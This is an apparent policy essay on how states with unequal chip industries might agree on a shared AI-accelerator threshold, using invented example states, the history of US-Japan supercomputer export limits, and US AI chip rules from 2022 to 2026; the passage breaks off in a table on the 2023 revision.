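# Negotiating a common chip threshold among states with unequal chip industries

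## What a chip threshold is and whom it binds

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI very fast. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU, which developed from the graphics card, though several firms now design other kinds. A big data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. They are expensive, few factories can make them, and an inspector can count them, which makes them more attractive to regulate than software. The United States already decides which accelerators its firms may sell to China, and the European Union and other governments keep their own export lists. Some researchers want to go further, with treaties under which states would declare the accelerators they hold, cap them, or open them to inspection.

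A rule governing chips usually defines which ones it covers by a chip threshold, a performance figure at or above which the rule applies. Agreeing on that figure is difficult because leading states have firms that design the best accelerators, lagging states have firms that design weaker ones, and importing states buy all or nearly all of theirs. The same threshold therefore covers very different fractions of each state's chips, and anyone who knows roughly what each state owns can work out before talks open which states a proposed threshold favours.

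### Chips a state sells and chips it holds

A chip threshold can be an export threshold, which determines the chips a state's firms need a licence to sell abroad, or a treaty threshold, which determines the chips the state itself must declare, limit or open to inspection. Governments have adopted export thresholds for AI chips, but treaty thresholds for them have so far only been proposed.

Export rules don't cover every chip that a treaty threshold would. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which sets out the EU's list of goods with both civil and military uses, sellers need authorisation when listed goods leave the Union, cross it in transit, or reach another country through an EU broker. An accelerator that stays in Frankfurt for its whole working life needs no authorisation. American export law reaches further, because it also governs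 resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, but it still doesn't cover a chip that Google designs and installs in its own data centre in Iowa. A treaty threshold would apply to that chip from the day Google switched it on.

A government can also license exports of chips above its own threshold. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated had nine times the processing power that US thresholds permitted. McGuire opposed the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The administration made this exception without changing the threshold. A state bound by a treaty could not do that by itself.

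A leading state has good reason to want a low threshold for export controls and a high one for a treaty that covers its own chips. It loses some sales under a low export threshold, but its officials can license friendly states, refuse rivals and change the threshold the next year. If a treaty used the same low threshold, nearly every data centre in the country would be subject to declaration and inspection, and no licensing officer could grant exceptions. A lagging state wants both thresholds high, so that it can buy better foreign chips and keep its own chips outside the treaty's rules. An importing state cares most about the export threshold, which another state sets.

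This leaves the leading state in the embarrassing position of explaining why chips above a certain figure are too dangerous to ship to a rival but harmless at home. It can reasonably reply that export controls and a treaty threshold serve different purposes. McGuire describes the American controls as an attempt to maximise a lead over China, so they depend on who gets the chip, whereas a treaty threshold is meant to let each side see what the other has. The reply is consistent, but in making it the leading state effectively admits that the export threshold was never a judgement about the chip itself, and a lagging state has little reason to accept as neutral a number that came out of an effort to hold it back.

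### Total processing performance

A threshold needs a measure that officials can compute for any chip. The United States uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls:

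TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and a neural network consists largely of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The speed on a manufacturer's data sheet usually includes the 2 already, so one can multiply that speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

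Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. Many chips do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so the product stays about the same. The Bureau gives the example of 4,800, the main US threshold, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If the product varies with bit length, the highest value counts. The speed used is the highest the manufacturer claims in its published material, excluding any gain from skipping zeros in the data.

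The threshold suits a treaty because two states that distrust each other can read the same data sheet, and nobody has to open or test a chip. This works less well for a chip that has no data sheet, such as one that a company designs for its own use and never advertises. Even the factory may not know such a chip's TPP. The Bureau ran into this problem with foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and with the firms that package the finished silicon. It therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip is over the threshold unless an approved designer attests otherwise or the maker can show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The maker can estimate that number by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. A treaty would probably need a similar fallback.

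TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, but actual performance also depends on other things, above all memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can fetch data) and software. A Reuters explainer, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,840 and Huawei's Ascend 910C a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters as high. Yet according to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performs only 60% as well as the H100, an older Nvidia chip that resembles the H200 but has less memory bandwidth. US rules also use a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon that uses modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 500 square millimetres of such silicon has a density of 8.

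### Who designs accelerators, who makes them and who buys them

Five companies design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI chip sales* by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American, and Huawei is Chinese. China's other designers include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, all of which are raising production, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 report on whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia.

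Taiwan and South Korea are home to none of the five big chip designers, but every change in a US export line affects them because of what their firms manufacture. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in a leading accelerator. US rules prohibit Chinese firms from using foreign factories for advanced AI chips, which pushes Huawei towards SMIC, China's leading foundry. The rules have not fully worked. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic silicon from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* relays a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after Washington, in November 2026, closed a self-certification route that had let foundries clear advanced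 chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

A company can do much of its work outside the country where it is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records for 47 countries and territories which elements local firms supply and which activities take place on local soil. Swiss-headquartered companies supply nine elements, but only one of the nine or so corresponding activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while Vietnam hosts four activities, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither having the firms nor hosting the activities gives a government control by itself. This matters for a treaty because a state can promise only what it can enforce.

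The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, including what China makes itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves some 18% for the rest of the world. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Rich countries with long histories in computing are importing states too, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputers. Importing states can still get very good chips. The United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025, which McGuire equates in processing power to half of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

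In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best American chip had about five times the TPP of the best Chinese chip, and he expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI found a gap of 6.75 times in September 2026. Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations a second at 4 bits (a TPP of 54,000), while Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2 quadrillion (a TPP of 8,000). Epoch AI expects a gap of roughly 17.5 times by 2027. The two forecasts agree closely, but both rely on Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans, so they are hardly independent.

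The size of the gap depends on the measure. The better-equipped version of the Ascend 950 has half the memory bandwidth of the B300, 4 terabytes a second compared with 8, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches 22. The gap is wider in total output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, and it puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's when weighted by TPP.

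### Three invented states

Suppose State A, the leader, holds 900,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 300,000 with a TPP of 5,000. State B, which lags, holds 200,000 at 12,000 and 600,000 at 5,000. State C imports its chips and holds 50,000 at 16,000, all from A. These stocks are made up, but the top TPPs for A and B are close to those of the H200 and the Ascend 910C. A treaty could set its threshold at 4,800, the American export figure; at 6,000, the European one; or at 14,000, which no government uses and which falls between the TPPs of B's best chip and A's.

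| Minimum TPP | Share of A's chips covered | Share of B's chips covered | Share of C's chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 100% (1,200,000) | 100% (800,000) | 100% (50,000) |
| 6,000 | 75% (900,000) | 25% (200,000) | 100% (50,000) |
| 14,000 | 75% (900,000) | 0% | 100% (50,000) |

Raising the threshold from 4,800 to 6,000 exempts three quarters of B's stock and a quarter of A's. Raising it from 6,000 to 12,000 changes nothing, because nobody in the example owns a chip between those figures. Real accelerators also come in a limited number of models, so the share covered changes in jumps. A threshold's effect depends on which models fall on each side of it, and negotiators debating 7,000 against 9,000 may be arguing over a range that contains no chips.

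B does better than A at thresholds of 6,000 and 14,000, and they tie at 4,800. No other threshold would cover a larger share of B's stock than of A's. This is true whenever each state's chips are ranked from best to worst and A's chip is at least as good as B's at every relative position, such as a tenth of the way down each ranking. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If a threshold covers the top 25% of B's chips, then the chip 25% of the way down B's ranking meets it. A's chip at that position is at least as good, so it also meets the threshold, as does every chip ranked above it. The threshold therefore covers at least 25% of A's chips. The same argument applies to any percentage and any threshold.

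In the example, shares can still be equal if the threshold is 5,000 or lower, where it covers everything A and B own, or above 16,000, where it covers nothing. At any threshold in between, B comes out ahead.

The condition for this result can fail, because a leading state has usually been buying accelerators for longer and may have many old ones. If A had another million chips at a TPP of 2,000, a threshold of 4,800 would cover 55% of A's stock and 100% of B's. A's diplomats would surely quote the 55%, but the extra million would change nobody's duties, since A would still have to declare the same 1.2 million chips. Including old chips and gaming cards in the total affects only how the deal looks, and states may fight over it for that reason.

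B can improve its position by arguing for a higher threshold, and the wider the technical gap, the more thresholds would favor it. If A's best chip is at 16,000, any threshold between 12,000 and 16,000 covers most of A's stock and none of B's. If A's best chip were a B300, that range would extend to 54,000. B's advantage fades as its own chips improve. McGuire interprets Huawei's plans to mean that it will release a chip stronger than the H200 in late 2027, at which point a threshold of 14,000 would begin to cover Huawei's new production.

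A has to change the form of the rule, and the most obvious way is to add exemptions. The US export rule already exempts chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Suppose A's 300,000 weaker chips are gaming cards, B's 600,000 are data-centre chips, and the treaty exempts gaming cards altogether. A threshold of 4,800 then covers 75% of A's stock and 100% of B's.

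A band, with a ceiling as well as a floor, can target particular states' chips more closely than a floor alone. A rule for chips from 4,800 up to 14,000 would cover a quarter of A's chips, all of B's and none of C's. It would also leave out the strongest chips in the world, which would be very hard to defend in public as a safety measure. Bands that put heavier duties on stronger chips are much easier to defend, but they again put A at a disadvantage.

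Export controls already vary by destination. The US list requires a licence to send chips in its strongest category to any country, but chips in a weaker band need one only for certain groups of countries. A treaty that worked the same way would impose different duties on different parties, and B would have to agree to that knowingly.

The proof above holds for any metric on which A's chips are at least as good at every position, so A would need a metric on which B scores higher. Performance density is unlikely to work, since Epoch AI puts TSMC's transistor density at about twice SMIC's. The size of the linked system might work. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. A system it planned to ship at the end of 2026 joins 8,192 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's current racks join 72. A threshold of 1,000 linked chips would cover the Huawei system but not the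 Nvidia rack. Epoch AI cautions that the two counts aren't directly comparable, because Huawei's network cannot let every chip communicate with every other at full speed, and Huawei's home government would certainly raise that point.

A threshold on memory bandwidth is a milder alternative. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* shows the two sides closer together on bandwidth than on raw arithmetic performance, so such a threshold could narrow the gap between A's share and B's but would not reverse it.

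All of C's chips are A's best model, so any threshold up to 16,000 covers C's whole stock, and any threshold high enough to exempt C also exempts A completely. If C had bought B's chips, rated at 12,000, a threshold of 14,000 would have exempted it. An importing state's interest in the number therefore depends on whose chips it buys. C has more to gain by bargaining for access than over the number, because it needs to know that a state that accepts inspection can buy the next generation of chips. Access is already in question for some importing states. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the US rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

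### What the shares leave out

The percentage of a state's chips that a threshold covers doesn't show how many chips the state must declare. At 6,000, the three states would declare 900,000, 200,000 and 50,000 chips, and the state with the highest percentage would declare by far the fewest. The percentage of chips covered also differs from the percentage of computing power covered. The 6,000 threshold covers 75% of A's chips but 91% of its total TPP, and 25% of B's chips but 44% of its total TPP. At 14,000, B would declare nothing while keeping chips with as much total TPP as 337,500 of A's best chips. If the treaty is meant to track who could train a very large model, that is a serious gap, and A's negotiators would be right to raise it, even though many weak chips are much harder to use well than fewer strong ones.

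The table also treats every covered chip as an equal burden. Under an export rule, the paperwork is small, at an estimated 29.4 minutes per licence application according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The larger burden is waiting for an answer and perhaps not getting one. Under a treaty, the burden depends on what crossing the threshold requires. Filing an annual count is easy, but letting foreign inspectors into a data centre could expose its location, its customers and what they run there. How much that matters varies by state. C's 50,000 chips might all be in one or two buildings that also serve its ministries. B may object more to the count than to the inspection if it wants to keep its rival from knowing how few, or how many, good chips it has. Outside estimates of such totals can be rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the equivalent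 of about 2.8 million H100s, but only to within an order of magnitude.

Part of that uncertainty comes from chips that a state holds but neither made nor lawfully bought. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. A treaty threshold applies to whatever chips a state holds, however it got them. B's count of covered chips at a threshold of 14,000 therefore stays at zero only as long as B owns none of A's chips, or admits to none.

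Chips held abroad are harder still, because it is unclear which state they should count toward. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that Chinese firms rent about a fifth of their computing power from data centres in other countries. Its April estimate was more than a third, so the figure is uncertain, but the amount is large either way. Among the overseas sites that Epoch AI tracks and that appear to have Chinese tenants, about 94% of the capacity is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. A treaty could assign those chips to the state where they are located, or to the home state of either the company that owns them or the company that uses them.

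In the example, suppose B's firms rent all 50,000 of C's chips, in data centres that belong to a company from A. If chips count towards the state where they are located, the table does not change. If they count towards the owner's state, C has no chips to declare and A's share at 6,000 rises from 75% to 76%. If they count towards the user's state, C again has none, and B's share rises from 25% to 29% at 6,000 and from zero to 6% at 14,000. The November 2026 US rule is based on use. It requires a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives firms with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. It adds up computing power across linked sites, so splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the requirement. ChinaTalk reads the rule as not covering data centres inside the United States, which would leave out a Chinese firm that rents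 its chips in Virginia.

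## The supercomputer limits agreed by the United States, Japan and their allies

The nearest precedent for a shared chip threshold is an agreement on supercomputers. In 1984 the United States and Japan began to control supercomputer exports together. The two countries made nearly all of the machines (Cray was the best-known American maker, and the Japanese makers were NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi), and buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons. Officials then spent some twenty years arguing over how fast a computer had to be before its maker needed a licence to export it.

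### CoCom and the accord with Japan

The United States and Japan already belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept a common list of controlled goods, met regularly in Paris and could block one another's exports. The system worked well for fast computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, found few cases in which a hostile state had secretly obtained and used a fast Western computer during the Cold War.

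CoCom's restrictions applied to communist countries, not to countries such as India and Israel. The 1984 accord between the United States and Japan covered those countries, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress. The United States needed Japan's cooperation because Japanese firms had begun to compete at the top of the market, so a country that was refused an American supercomputer might be able to buy a Japanese one.

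The accord had no published threshold for its first seven years. The two governments coordinated exports of a list of about ten of the fastest models, and the Commerce Department added new machines once they exceeded 100 Mflops (100 million floating-point operations per second). Because there were only a few manufacturers, officials could settle most questions privately. American firms disliked the secrecy and came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that Japan held its own producers to looser standards.

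Congress forced the government to define a supercomputer publicly. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. Industry thought this was too low, and in January 1990 the department proposed three thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with stricter safeguards for some destinations than for others.

Arguments over such figures mattered little for the biggest Japanese machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, a project of Japan's Information Processing Society, gives these peak speeds for the largest model in each range:

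| Announced | Maker and range | Peak speed (Mflops) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | NEC SX-1 and SX-2 | 1,300 | 13 (threshold of 1984) |
| 1987 | Hitachi S-820 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1988 | Fujitsu VP2000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1989 | NEC SX-3 | 22,000 | 220 |
| 1992 | Hitachi S-3800 | 32,000 | about 160 (threshold of 1991) |

### From 195 to 1,500

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). An exporter calculates a rate for each processor, adjusts it for the length of the numbers, and combines the results for the whole machine. Because the measure also counts arithmetic on whole numbers, officials could use it to rate office computers as well as Crays. For scientific machines, one Mtops is roughly the same as one Mflops.

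A year later, the United States and Japan renegotiated their accord using the new unit and defined a supercomputer as any machine of 195 Mtops or more. Each government got 30 days to review the other's licence applications. Controls varied with the buyer's country. The two suppliers imposed none on each other, buyers in Britain or France faced minimal ones, South Korea and Sweden had to submit a safeguards plan, and a country such as Iran could expect a refusal. The White House (1991) announced that both governments would consult before every export to a country of concern, and that they hoped several European countries whose firms were starting to make supercomputers would join.

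The new threshold lasted about two and a half years. As ordinary American products caught up with it, the law began to treat makers of workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because her company was already building workstations that exceeded the limits.

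In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to raise the threshold for supercomputers to 2,000 Mtops and CoCom's general threshold for computers to 500 Mtops. Industry lobbyists had asked for exactly these figures, as HPC Select News reported in *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). An alliance of 13 companies, including Cray, IBM, Sun and Silicon Graphics, had spent six weeks sending chief executives to Washington.

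The United States wanted a supercomputer threshold of 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would agree only to 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration, which then ran US export controls, published the compromise in the rule *Computers* (1994) and said the United States was still seeking 2,000. The rule also brought American licensing into line with a recent CoCom change to 260 Mtops, about half the figure Washington had proposed.

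The United States, though the leading state, wanted the higher export threshold because the Clinton administration also wanted to sell computers, and most of the machines just above the existing threshold were American. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a later review by Congress's auditors, reports that about 85% of the fast computers US firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997 performed between 2,000 and 5,000 Mtops. Two of the three Japanese makers competed mainly at 20,000 and above. Raising the threshold from 1,500 to 5,000 would have freed most American exports and very little of what those two firms sold.

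American companies accused Japan of stalling to shield its manufacturers from stronger competitors, according to Odessey (1995) in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, a report for the US government's information agency. This is one side's account, and Japan also had a security reason to be careful about what China could buy.

### Washington goes ahead

By 1995 the Pentagon wanted a threshold of 7,000 Mtops, and the dispute with Japan intensified. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article in the Tokyo newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, quoted a State Department memo from that July. The memo proposed ending the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" threshold. The memo also questioned whether the accord was worth keeping if the new threshold left American firms with a near monopoly on the machines above it.

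The memo's reasoning fits poorly with the explanation above, since a near American monopoly at the top of the market would mean that most of Japan's machines had fallen below the threshold. The article likewise described Japanese supercomputers as competing only with the slowest American ones. GAO, however, asked the manufacturers and found that two of the three Japanese firms made high-end machines, which fits the peak speeds in the table. GAO's account seems more accurate, although it describes the market three years later, and the mix of machines may have changed by then.

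Within the American government, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed the change, while Commerce sided with the Pentagon. In December 1995 a Commerce official, William Reinsch, told reporters that talks with Japan had ended successfully and that the United States would issue its own new rules. Officials declined to say whether Japan had accepted the American thresholds or the two sides had settled the matter some other way.

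The US rules of January 1996 divided the world into four tiers, an approach Washington later used again for AI chips. Western Europe and Japan needed no licence for any computer. Countries in the second tier, including most of Latin America, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 Mtops. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the threshold was 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Countries in the fourth tier, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing. By 1998 Japan and Germany also controlled exports of computers above 2,000 Mtops to specified destinations. Japan had refused that threshold in 1993.

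### What the buyers wanted

States without supercomputer makers took no part in setting these limits, and their aims differed from those of the suppliers. In the mid-1980s India asked for a Cray XMP-24, hoping to buy at least two machines to forecast the monsoon. India and the United States were deadlocked over safeguards for a year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In 1987 India settled for a weaker model, the XMP-14, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

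K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, had to defend the purchase in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that November. He said the XMP-14 met India's needs and used the same processors as the XMP-24. He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that American exports to India kept pace with advancing technology. India had in effect accepted a lower limit in return for a promise that it would rise.

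The Cray supercomputer at a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi came with strict conditions and remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram in *Fray over Cray*. A US limit of 900 Mtops made Cray abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1991, Business Standard reported, and Washington lifted the limit only in 1993, once computers of that speed were on general sale. By then an Indian state laboratory had built its own supercomputer, the Param. The refusals may have sped up that project, though the Param still ran on American microprocessors.

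Buyers also cared about who would inspect their computers. China refused on-site checks of the computers it had bought until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. Even Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors; they did the checks themselves and passed on the results. Israel wanted an American supercomputer for a site closed to outsiders, and a US review panel voted against the sale. According to the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, the vote was reversed after the threshold for a mandatory security plan rose to 7,000 Mtops, because the machine then needed no plan. The threshold therefore decided whether Americans could enter the Israeli site, and a treaty threshold for AI chips would decide something similar.

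American officials who inspected a computer could confirm that it was still where the seller had sent it, but Energy Department laboratory staff told GAO that a user could easily conceal what it was doing with the machine. To check, specialists would have had to go through the computer's internal records.

### Whether buyers could go elsewhere

The usual argument against a threshold was that buyers would get the same computer from someone else. US law calls this foreign availability, which exists when controlled countries can get comparable goods from outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the controls pointless. The argument holds when a rival can buy an equivalent machine from a third country, because the exporter then loses a sale and the control protects nothing.

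Goodman and colleagues made a broader argument that didn't depend on foreign makers. They set three conditions for a control. Some important military problems must require fast computers, hostile states must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that let governments control them. The first condition sets an upper limit on the threshold, because a threshold above the speed that a weapons problem needs would leave machines that can solve it uncontrolled. The third sets a lower limit, because small, cheap computers sold in the thousands through resellers will reach everyone even if the law forbids it. A sensible threshold lies between the two limits, and none exists if the lower limit rises above the upper one.

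For mid-1995 they put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Above it they found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops and a cluster of operational uses starting at about 10,000. But they expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so uncontrollable computers would overtake the start of the first cluster within about two years and the start of the second by the end of the decade. They still concluded that controls remained viable in the short term, although they thought many military uses were already possible on machines nobody could control.

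GAO found that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that computers below these speeds were uncontrollable. The study's tests were vague (tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units), and it did not estimate what better enforcement would cost. The team also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines, although the government had asked it to. Goodman told GAO that the government didn't collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had chosen a threshold of 2,000 Mtops for military buyers in the third tier when the study they relied on had concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled.

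GAO then looked for foreign sellers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market outside the United States. The other makers were the three Japanese firms, a German firm that had sold several machines above 2,000 Mtops to third-tier countries, and a British firm that had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar to the American ones. China's fastest confirmed machine reached about 2,500 Mtops, India's reached about 2,000, and Russia had probably never built anything faster than 2,000.

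The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea and that what mattered was how widely the technology had spread. GAO pointed out that the department had told Congress that March that "the key to effective export controls is setting control levels above foreign availability". The criticism was fair, but GAO had tested only one of the two ways a buyer can get around a threshold, which is to buy from a foreign maker. The Stanford team worried mainly about American machines passing through resellers, and counting foreign makers doesn't measure how often that happens.

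Known violations partly support this worry. After the thresholds rose in 1996, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million. A Chinese military weapons research institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor. The United States eventually got the Sun computer back, and Russia moved its IBM computers to a commercial centre, so enforcement partly worked in these cases, but nobody knows how many violations it missed. For AI chips, leakage matters more than foreign rivals do, given the scale of smuggling into China.

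### Machines that grow after the sale

Another weakness of a threshold on a single computer, or on a single accelerator, is that buyers can add computing power after export. Some machines of the 1990s let owners add processors without the vendor's help or knowledge, so a computer could be exported below the threshold and later exceed it. Owners could also link many small computers into a cluster. When GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine, they had no evidence of it. In 1999, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were clustering weaker computers to get more speed. Both findings can be true because linking lawfully bought computers doesn't break a limit on the speed of each one.

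The Stanford team's 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, discussed licensing each computer at the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, a remedy that covers added processors but not clusters.

Meanwhile, advances in computing kept pushing the thresholds up. For civilian buyers in China and Russia, the American threshold rose from 7,000 Mtops in 1996 to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last increase, because a popular server with 32 of them ran at about 190,000 Mtops. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, at least four times the speed that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier. President Clinton had by then called for an end to the controls, arguing that no meaningful standard existed,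 but an act of Congress kept them in place.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, a measure that American officials and companies had reportedly helped to devise. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as the adjusted peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or longer, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Numbers of that length matter for the physics of weapons but much less for AI, which runs mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip with a TPP of 16,000 would have an adjusted peak performance of zero if it could not process numbers of at least 64 bits. The governments' common measure for powerful computers was therefore a poor way to identify the accelerators that later worried them.

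### Why one agreement outlived the other

CoCom closed in March 1994, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. The US-Japan accord continued, and GAO still described it as in force in 1998. The accord therefore depended less on a shared adversary than one might expect. From the start, the two governments had also used it to keep supercomputers from states that might build nuclear weapons, and that purpose outlasted the Soviet Union. As the only two parties, they also needed only each other's consent.

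The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, had 33 members, including Russia, a former target of CoCom's controls. As the talks to create it neared their end in December 1995, computers were among the few items still in dispute. The United States wanted members to consult one another before shipping controlled goods, but under the final agreement they report transfers twice a year and each decides for itself what to license. Unlike in CoCom, no member can stop another's sale, and a member may sell what another has just refused to sell. Members still change the common list by consensus, which has recently led to a deadlock.

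The accord probably lasted mainly because so few companies made supercomputers. Two governments could cover nearly the whole market, and a buyer refused by one could turn only to the other. Their control was already less secure by late 1990, when several European firms not bound by the accord seemed ready to enter the market. The United States had some leverage, since the State Department could threaten to walk away and American companies made most of the world's fast computers, but Japan still refused to move from 1,500 for about two years. Washington eventually adopted its own tiers rather than wait for a new joint definition.

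The accord weakened mainly because computers improved faster than officials revised the limit. Goodman and colleagues urged a review at least once a year and observed that the government tended to delay reviews until industry pressure became intense. Each revision then reopened the dispute over whose products it would free.

The same two governments later avoided some of that in a separate arrangement on how Japanese public bodies buy supercomputers. In a 2019 exchange of letters, the Government of Japan (2019) raised the threshold for those purchases from 50 trillion to 2,000 trillion operations per second and scheduled increases of 20% in each of the next two years. After 2021 the threshold was to stay the same until the governments exchanged letters again. They agreed to review in 2022 whether to continue the annual rises or choose another rate based on international supercomputer rankings.

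## The US thresholds for AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The Wassenaar members' shared measure of computer speed could not distinguish AI chips from other chips, so the United States wrote its own test in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new control as unilateral in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and promised to replace it if a multilateral group adopted one. Meanwhile, the United States could choose and revise the test without persuading Japan, which it had had to do in the 1990s. The test became entry 3A090 of the US control list, and the Bureau has rewritten that entry several times.

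### Fast chips with fast links

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by its bit length, an early version of TPP, had to reach 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips, not counting its memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition aimed the rule at chips that suit large clusters. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, and a fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting. The rule applied only to China, and licensing officers reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

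A chip that missed either condition was outside the control, and link speed was the easier one to give up. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100, kept most of their arithmetic performance, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

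Exporters also had trouble calculating the 2022 figure because the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The Bureau accepted the complaint and worked with a technical advisory committee to rewrite the measure around multiply-accumulate steps, which produced the TPP formula in use today. Under the 2022 wording, two treaty parties could have calculated different totals from the same data sheet.

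### Performance density

The October 2023 revision dropped link speed and sorted data-centre chips by TPP and performance density:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stronger |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Stronger |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Weaker |
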